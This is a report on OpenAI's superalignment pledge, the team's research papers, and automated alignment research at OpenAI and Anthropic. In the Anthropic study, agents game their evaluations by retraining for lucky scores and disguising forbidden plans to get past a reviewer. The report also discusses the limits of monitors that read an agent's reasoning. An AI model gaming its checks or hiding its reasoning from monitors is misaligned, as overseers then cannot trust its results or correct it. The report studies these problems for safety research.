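On 22 July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) sent Altman twelve questions. The first was whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They wanted to know what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was using for that research if not.

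Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month that in July 2023 the company had made a multi-year commitment to AI safety of at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured. He said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it. Altman made the same claim in a post on X around the same time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* described this as a promise of 20% of the company's computing resources, which leaves out the limit to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In his passage on the pledge, Kwon did not say how much of those resources the company had used.

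OpenAI has the stronger case that the promised compute was not reserved for one team. In the fuller statement further down its 2023 announcement, it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike said the same at the time. Critics can point to the opening paragraph, which announced the new team and the 20% in one sentence and assigned the compute to "this effort". That wording encouraged people to think of the compute as the team's budget.

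The promised compute was for superintelligence alignment, a much narrower category than AI safety. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI said the new team's work would be in addition to separate work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on reducing misuse, bias and disinformation. That separate work is also AI safety, and a company that sells AI products has to pay for a good deal of it anyway.

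Suppose OpenAI's target is 20 units of computing power by July 2027, and each year it uses 3 units on superintelligence alignment and 4 on making its current products safe. After four years it will have used 12 units on superintelligence alignment, the original purpose, and missed the target. Under the wording of Kwon's letter, both kinds of work count, so the total is 28 units and OpenAI exceeds the target.

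In OpenAI's defence, the senators' question had already replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", and Kwon used their term. But they had also asked about a share of all OpenAI's computing resources, and Kwon corrected that by restoring the original limit. He could have corrected the purpose too. Instead he wrote that the broad purpose had always been the intention, which the 2023 text contradicts. The pledge on superintelligence alignment therefore counts as redefined. This verdict is based on OpenAI's own two statements, not on any anonymous source.

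The new promise cannot be checked from public evidence because it has no end date beyond "multi-year" and does not define safety work. If the original promise meant 20 units in total, its deadline of July 2027 is still ahead, and only OpenAI has the records to show whether that promise has been met.

### Who left, and which groups came next?

According to Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names eight who left after or around the same time as the team's leaders. They include Jeffrey Wu and Schulman, who three months earlier had been due to take over Leike's duties. By then, all three people who wrote OpenAI's August 2022 alignment plan had left the company.

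Kokotajlo thought that people were individually giving up as OpenAI turned towards products, but he said he could not explain every resignation. His count is one former employee's estimate, and some of the departures happened after he had left. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

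OpenAI had a separate group, AGI Readiness, that considered the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. It existed alongside the superalignment team and outlasted it. Rosie Campbell, who worked in the group, testified in 2026 that its members were particularly concerned about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was going to dissolve this group too. Members could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. According to the Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony, the superalignment team closed at the same time as AGI Readiness, but the May 2024 date in Fortune is more reliable because Fortune reported the closure as it happened.

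Altman announced another group, Mission Alignment, on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, led the group of seven. Data Phoenix quotes OpenAI's description of it as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the impact of AI. Despite the group's name, its job was not to make AI systems do what people intend, and at that size it could hardly replace a research team of about 25.

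OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment early in 2026 and moved its seven staff to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", studying how AI would change the world. On 8 July, less than six months after taking the title, he announced that he would leave on the 24th. According to 莊's Chinese-language article *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌*, he said that there was no particular reason, that he had been thinking about leaving for a long time and that he could also work for safe AGI outside a leading laboratory. The same article notes that Andrea Vallone, who had worked on how ChatGPT responds to users in emotional distress, left in late 2025 and joined Leike's team at Anthropic.

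Others left later. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. They mostly worked on different problems from the superalignment team, and senior staff also leave companies for ordinary reasons. Their departures show heavy turnover among the people responsible for safety at OpenAI, but not how much alignment research the company was doing, which depends on the newer plans and teams it has announced since 2024.

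### What the trial settled

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and former insiders testified under oath, some of them on video.

Campbell told the court that during her years there OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. She thought it would be difficult to achieve the mission without the kind of work her group and the superalignment team had done. When OpenAI's lawyers asked whether developing AI required massive amounts of computing power, she agreed that commercial products did, but said such power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported Altman's position that only a for-profit structure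 could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. If he is right, the products that competed with the alignment researchers for chips also helped to pay for them. That could justify giving the team less than it asked for, but it does not explain why OpenAI promised a fifth.

Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He said that about 200 people worked on safety there, in teams that included safety systems, preparedness, model policy and investigations. That figure isn't comparable with Kokotajlo's 16, because much of the work Kolter described, such as training models to answer correctly and monitoring their use after release, concerns current products. Kolter also joined the board in August 2024, three months after OpenAI closed the superalignment team, so he was not there when executives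 were turning down its requests. Campbell was there but worked in another group, so neither was well placed to say how much computing power the team had received.

Murati's recorded testimony concerned trust among the executives. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". If that is accurate, it might help explain how the private budget came to differ so much from the public pledge, but it is not evidence that the two differed.

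The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had warned the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC News. The jury considered claims of breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, both about what OpenAI's founders had done with a nonprofit that Musk helped to fund. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims.

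The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or kept its promise about computing power. OpenAI won, but the verdict is not a finding that it treated safety properly, and no court has accepted or rejected the testimony against it. Musk said he would appeal.

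## What did the superalignment team's research show?

The team was sometimes short of computing power, but it produced research that is now public. OpenAI had divided the 2023 plan into scalable oversight, generalisation, robustness (an automated search for bad behaviour), interpretability and adversarial testing on deliberately misaligned models. Three papers, on oversight, generalisation and interpretability, each carry a credit to one of the team's subgroups. The generalisation paper came out while the team existed, and OpenAI published the other two in June 2024, a few weeks after closing the team.

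The credits are for whole projects, so they don't show that every author belonged to the team. Leike co-authored all three papers. Sutskever and Jeffrey Wu co-authored the generalisation and interpretability papers.

### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

Nobody had a superhuman model to practise on, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor to train a much larger one. They hoped that the large model already knew, from its original training on text, what a safe program or an honest answer looks like, and that the small model's labels would only have to bring that knowledge out. The danger was that the large model would instead learn to copy the labels, including the wrong ones.

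The researchers trained a small model, the supervisor, on questions with correct answers, then had it label new questions. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers instead, to find the best score they could expect from it. All the models shared GPT-4's general design, and the largest model's original training used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest's.

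The main measure was the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best score − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so it has recovered 50%. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0%, and one that matches the model trained on correct answers scores 100%. The measure doesn't show how large the gap is. With scores of 88%, 89% and 90%, the student has also recovered 50%, but it has gained only one point. A student can also recover most of the gap and still make many mistakes. If the student in the first example recovered 80% of the gap, it would still get 16% of the questions wrong.

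Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. For the language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, into yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best first move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the supervisor's labels | What helped | Effect |
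|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers | Nearly 80% with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as student |
| Chess | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; over 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size | Higher, especially for larger students |
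| Reward modelling | About 10%; almost never over 20% | First training the student on the ChatGPT conversations without the human preferences | 10 to 20 points higher |

The student models outperformed their supervisors on almost every task, which was not guaranteed. But the method did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align their products. A student that recovers a tenth of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own full capability has learned little beyond its supervisor's judgement. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

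The improvement on language tasks came from an extra training term called an auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary training always pushes the student towards the supervisor's label. The extra term pushes it towards its own answer when it is confident, even if the label contradicts it. For example, if the supervisor labels a program dangerous but the student leans strongly towards "safe", the term weakens the push towards "dangerous". Students trained this way copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The size of the gain is less clear, because the paper reports that ordinary training closed about half the gap in one place and about 25% in another. The term raised that to nearly 80%, a gain of somewhere between 30 and 55 points. It made smaller students slightly worse and did not help on every dataset.

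The chess result is relevant to OpenAI's idea of using each model to help align the next. When Burns and colleagues placed two intermediate-sized models between the supervisor and the student, the largest students recovered more of the performance gap. In early experiments, the same procedure brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. The results gave some support for taking small steps, but only on chess, where large steps had worked badly.

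The researchers also found that when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse, before it had gone through the data once. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on language tasks, but the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have.

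*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this warning with mathematical bounds on the student's error and with experiments on language models and simpler neural networks. According to the bounds, the main limits come from the supervisor and the training objective. The student should not train too long on weak labels, and the supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. This qualifies the most hopeful reading of the 2023 results, that even a very poor supervisor would be good enough.

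The 2025 paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the supervisor's error were 0.30 and the disagreement 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error would be at most 0.20. This matters because disagreement can be measured without knowing the right answers, and Burns and colleagues had listed estimating a student's errors without correct labels as an open problem. But a student can also disagree with its supervisor by being wrong, so a developer would first need to know that the assumptions hold for its own model.

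### How the experiment differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic. The first is that a superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. Their large models had no comparable training in imitating small models, and the largest ones copied their supervisors' errors least.

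The team tested an extreme version of this problem by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so the model could simply copy it. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to under 5% with the confidence loss. The test exaggerates the difficulty, because a real model would have to work out what its supervisor would say. It still shows that the main result depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy.

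The kind of mistake a supervisor makes matters as well as the number. If it mislabels a tenth of the questions at random, the student can largely ignore the errors because they have no pattern to learn, but if it mislabels the longest tenth, the student can learn the rule. The researchers gave students labels with the same accuracy but different patterns of error, and the results varied widely. Human reviewers' errors probably follow patterns too, since reviewers are more likely to miss a flaw in a long program than in a short one.

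The second reason is that the large models may have seen people answer similar questions correctly in their original training text, whereas nobody has written down superhuman answers for a future model to read. Burns and colleagues tested this with images. An older image-recognition system, AlexNet, supervised newer models that had learned from pictures without any labels, and the newer models recovered about half the gap. This suggests that the effect does not depend on having seen the answers, although recognising pictures is very different from judging alignment research.

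The researchers also did not know how developers would build superhuman models. They left out the reinforcement learning that normally follows reward modelling, in which a model may find answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong. The wider plan also assumed that a model that had just finished its original training would have no long-term goals and would not deceive its supervisors, and that progress would be gradual enough to use somewhat superhuman models to work on the alignment problem. The researchers said these assumptions might not hold by default and needed testing.

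### Critics that help people find bugs

The oversight group worked on improving the supervisor, the other half of the training problem. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to write criticisms of ChatGPT's code. In one example, a user wanted a function that opened files only in a certain folder. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT detected that another folder whose name started the same way would also pass the check.

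To help train a new critic model, contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train the critic with RLHF. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell which criticisms identified it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

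The human reviewers came from the contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors, who did not know who or what had written each review, preferred the model's criticisms to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, the paper reports 63%. *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's summary for general readers, describes the 63% as a preference over ChatGPT's own criticisms rather than human ones.

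The plan needed AI critics to make people better judges. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and a second contractor preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time. But the teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They made fewer false claims than the model, but more than people working alone. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so in this experiment they mostly filtered out its false alarms.

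McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critic, the rating fell that far in only 6% of cases. The result shows that the critic could direct people to mistakes in OpenAI's real training data. But the critic also chose which answers to question, so the gap may not come only from the help reviewers received, and 24% is not the share of all "flawless" answers that were bad.

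The most important limit is that nobody trained a new version of ChatGPT on the improved reviews to see whether it behaved better. McAleese and colleagues said this would be expensive, and assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better models. They warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own. The code samples were usually short, whereas real bugs can span many parts of a program, and planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally.

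McAleese and colleagues concluded that typical people could no longer judge models' output consistently without help, a change from OpenAI's view in 2022. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was starting to build critics into its process for collecting human feedback, but it gave no date or target for how much of that work would use them.

### Reading GPT-4's internal activity

Language models are hard to interpret because each number inside them seems to help represent many ideas at once. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a second network to rewrite GPT-4's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for one idea that a person can recognise. One feature responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

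The second network, a sparse autoencoder, gives every feature a score, keeps only the highest few and uses those to approximate the original activity. If six features score 0.1, 3.0, 0.4, 0, 2.2 and 0.3 and the limit is two, the network keeps the 3.0 and the 2.2 and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the original activity and the rebuilt version. Earlier autoencoders used a penalty to discourage high scores, which limited the number of active features but also shrank the scores that mattered. Fixing the number of active features made the penalty unnecessary.

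Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Without countermeasures, as many as 90% of the features in large autoencoders stopped responding to anything, but the researchers held this to 7% in their largest one.

Gao and colleagues then measured how much of GPT-4 the features had captured by replacing the activity at one layer with the version rebuilt from the features. With this replacement, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power. They were right to prefer this comparison to a measure common in earlier work, which would have given a score of 98.2%. That measure compares the damage from the replacement with the damage from setting the activity to zero, and zeroing does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

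The team also found that the scoring method in OpenAI's earlier project on explaining GPT-2's neurons could reward explanations that were too broad. If a feature responded only to "don't stop" and "can't stop", an explanation that covered every use of "stop" would still score highly. The team tried a method that needed less computation and also checked for false matches, but it could describe only very simple patterns of words.

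OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledged that many of the features had no clear meaning and that the company lacked good ways to check its interpretations. A full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features, roughly 60 to 60,000 times as many as this autoencoder had. Even then, the features would show what was present at one point in the model, and researchers would still have to work out how the model computed and used them. OpenAI intended to test whether features could help it monitor and steer its most advanced models. The superalignment plan had included interpretability as a way to catch deceptive models, but the paper does not show that features can be used for this.

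Gao and colleagues thanked David Farhi for supporting their work after Leike and Sutskever left, so the project had a sponsor inside OpenAI at least until publication.

### The tests that are missing from the papers

None of the three papers tests a method on a deliberately misaligned model, the last step in the 2023 plan. The test with planted bugs comes closest, but people inserted those bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not train models to insert subtle flaws, leaving that for later work. A critic that finds a contractor's bugs may do much worse against a model trained to hide its own. The papers also don't carry out the plan's automated search for bad behaviour. They don't show whether others at OpenAI worked on these two parts, but they leave the checks untested against the kind of system that was the plan's main concern.

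OpenAI had also said it planned to share the results of the effort broadly. It did publish papers on oversight, generalisation and interpretability, and code for the last two. Outsiders can repeat the methods on other models, but they cannot reproduce every result, because the ChatGPT preference data is private and the autoencoders OpenAI released were for the much smaller GPT-2.

### Grants for outside researchers

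OpenAI also funded outside research on the problem. In December 2023 it launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing power and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment.

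The grant programme covered the three subjects the team published on and several others, including honesty and adversarial robustness, so it could have supported work that the team's own papers left out. But OpenAI announced it before anyone had received money, so the announcement shows only what the company intended to fund. Outsiders would need a list of recipients and amounts to judge whether OpenAI kept its pledge. Acknowledgements in the resulting papers would show what the money produced.

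OpenAI has since contributed to the Alignment Project, a fund with other backers. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. OpenAI joined later and gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of a total that has reached £27 million. The project has announced its first 60 grantees. It is a separate programme, so its grants don't show what happened to the $10 million.

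## Does the automated alignment researcher exist yet?

The superalignment plan depended on an automated alignment researcher. Leike had hoped to have it mostly finished by mid-2026, a year before the July 2027 deadline. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI was doing a large part of their research, and Anthropic had let its models run alignment experiments with little human help.

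There is a lot of evidence, much of it from the companies themselves, that AI speeds up research in general. Anthropic has also shown, in experiments mostly on small models, that AI can do alignment research when a test can score the result. The 2023 plan needed AI to go further and solve alignment problems whose answers people cannot score, which the main published studies do not test.

### OpenAI's research intern

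In October 2025 Altman set two new targets, an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first. It defined a research intern as an AI that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person "a few days".

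OpenAI measured how long its coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with some independence, spent running. Before June 2026 they ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The figure counts running time, regardless of what the agents achieved. If a researcher works eight hours while four agents run for 6.2 hours each, the agents have put in 3.1 workdays, even if they spent most of that time on the same bug. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly reads the number as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, which is a poor guide to how many researchers they could replace.

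The company also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks with no clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition, and the written findings include no success rate for tasks that take a few days. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

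The system needs help in more than half of its successful half-day tasks. Interns normally need direction too, so an ordinary reader of Altman's target would probably accept the system as an intern. The target therefore counts as met, on OpenAI's own account. In March 2026, according to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, the company was aiming for an "autonomous" research intern, a word that does not fit this system well. But the target should be judged by its earlier wording, which, as eWeek relays it, promised only an "intern-level" assistant.

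OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build better AI systems. It said it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It was also unsure how closely its own measures track research progress. For instance, researchers ran more experiments in 2026, but they also had much more computing power. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post at the same time calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

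OpenAI argued that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", but published no separate figures for alignment work. An agent's work fixing a broken training run counts toward the 3.1 workdays just as work studying deception does.

The March 2028 target also falls eight months after the 2023 plan's deadline. OpenAI never said that the new target replaced the old milestone. If the two targets are separate, the automated alignment researcher is not yet due. If the general researcher of 2028 is meant to fill the same role, OpenAI has postponed the milestone and widened its scope.

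### Is AI speeding up research in general?

Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, on 17 September 2026. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without a person involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude had reached this level for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

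Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. A model might rate Claude's work generously, or take a confident progress update as a sign of success. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise is large enough that a modest error in the ratings would not erase it, but it would be less certain if the error had grown over the same six months, for example because Claude's reports had become more polished.

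The company also disclosed how it divided its computing power in one week of July. Safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI research and about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic cautioned, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a leading model. Even so, Leike's hope that automation would let the small alignment field catch up depends on how companies assign their virtual researchers, and at 12%, safety gets one unit of this compute for about every seven that go elsewhere.

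In autumn 2026 METR reported on Anthropic's research from inside the company. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress that began in late 2025. METR made an explicit guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, relying on Anthropic's internal index of model capability and on data that outsiders cannot see. The report still changed minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes new forecasts by the AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and complains that people should have believed the companies' own accounts months earlier.

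Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, drew a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's figures. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, but estimated that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to be self-sustaining. He read OpenAI's data as showing that AI was automating only short pieces of the research process. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which used data up to October, he found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time in real work had grown far more slowly since June than influential forecasts implied. He attributes the gap to the forecasts' reliance on benchmarks, which favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong.

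Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not published as much detail as OpenAI, so he and METR mostly studied different companies. Their findings are also compatible, because agents that handle short tasks well can greatly speed up a research team even when they cannot run a project.

None of this settles how much faster alignment research is going. GovAI's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases.

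### Alignment research with a score

Anthropic has tested automated alignment research. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that retrains models to reduce failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested agents on a problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI, how to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in a total of 800 hours, for about $18,000, while two people recovered 23% in a week.

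The April study was about scalable oversight, but the experimenters could measure the trained model's performance, which gave the agents a number to improve. Their task was therefore easier to judge than the problem it was meant to help solve.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request in disguise), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task measures success) and concealing uncertainty. The models to be repaired were small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

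For each failure, four AI "librarians" surveyed the research literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent picked a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. Agents could see each other's methods and scores. Another Claude model read the code before training and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

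Burns and colleagues had scored their student models by the share of a gap they closed. The evaluator scored each method in a similar way, but measured the gap from the small model's original score to a perfect one. Each failure had three to five tests, and the evaluator combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closed 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average would be 43% but the geometric mean only 32%. A method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by improving one test result and ignoring the others.

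According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best method for each failure also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also mostly did well in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system stages difficult conversations and grades the model's worst behaviour.

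#### Why Anthropic does not call it a direct comparison

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The team implemented their ideas, trained the same small models and scored them the same way. The agents' best method did better on all seven failures that the humans tackled.

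| | Automated researchers | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures tackled | Ten | Seven |
| Time | Five agents for up to 48 hours per failure | Up to eight hours per person |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per failure | 30 ideas in total |
| Could improve an idea after seeing its score | Yes | No |
| Cost per hour | About $4 in model use | $150 in pay |

The row about improving an idea matters most. Research largely consists of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, which the human researchers could not do. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed a check on the model's general abilities scored above zero. By contrast, an agent whose method damaged the model could adjust it and resubmit. Chen and colleagues add that the best of 150 noisy scores will tend to be too high because it partly reflects luck. They therefore treat the result as evidence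 for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

Claude's best method on deception did only 20% better than the best human one. Anthropic's headline chart shows a larger difference, with the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, because the human figure is the average of six people's proposals.

The team also ran a fairer test of whether human ideas help, comparing 30 new runs that each started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so starting from a human idea didn't matter much, at least on these problems.

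#### What the scores leave out

Anthropic's summary overstates the result when it says that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. The check on general abilities would miss any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points, and Chen and colleagues say that it rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged. The repaired models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases. In five of them the drop was about 10 to 12 points, enough to make a developer hesitate to ship the model.

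Most of the methods came from the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents searched and tuned very effectively, which is what a lot of useful alignment work involves. These results are weaker evidence that they can find the new methods that OpenAI thought superintelligence would require.

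A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases the agent trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. In others it copied the format of a test into its training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. But the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic warned that future models might not reveal their cheating there. Leike had worried that an automated researcher might deliberately mislead its reviewers, and these agents tried to, though their attempts were crude and rare.

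Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to the bootstrapping idea, in which each model helps align a more capable successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

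This is the most encouraging result for the 2023 plan, but the step up in capability was tiny, from Sonnet 5's score of 156 on Epoch's general capability index to Opus 4.8's 158. The early version had already received some training on alignment-relevant data, and Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for the audit that produced the final scores. The experiment also didn't show whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning that developers use to make models more capable.

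### Questions without a score

The agents in Anthropic's study always knew what counted as success. Researchers often don't, and have to decide what evidence would answer a question or whether to abandon an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this kind of work, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. For each paper, an agent received the main question, $3,000 of model use, credits for chips and six days to write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because the original papers were not public, the agent could not look up the answers online.

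One question, which UK AISI researchers had worked on, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model built for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Chen and colleagues used. They did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing set-ups. But the authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 and the second 1 on a six-point scale. On the question about tables, the agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". On the question about personas, the agent had planned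 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

AI reviewers did better than AI researchers. Each research agent could send its draft to a separate reviewing agent, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made and never recommended acceptance. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The reviewers' performance gives some support to OpenAI's premise that judging research is easier than producing it. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as discerning.

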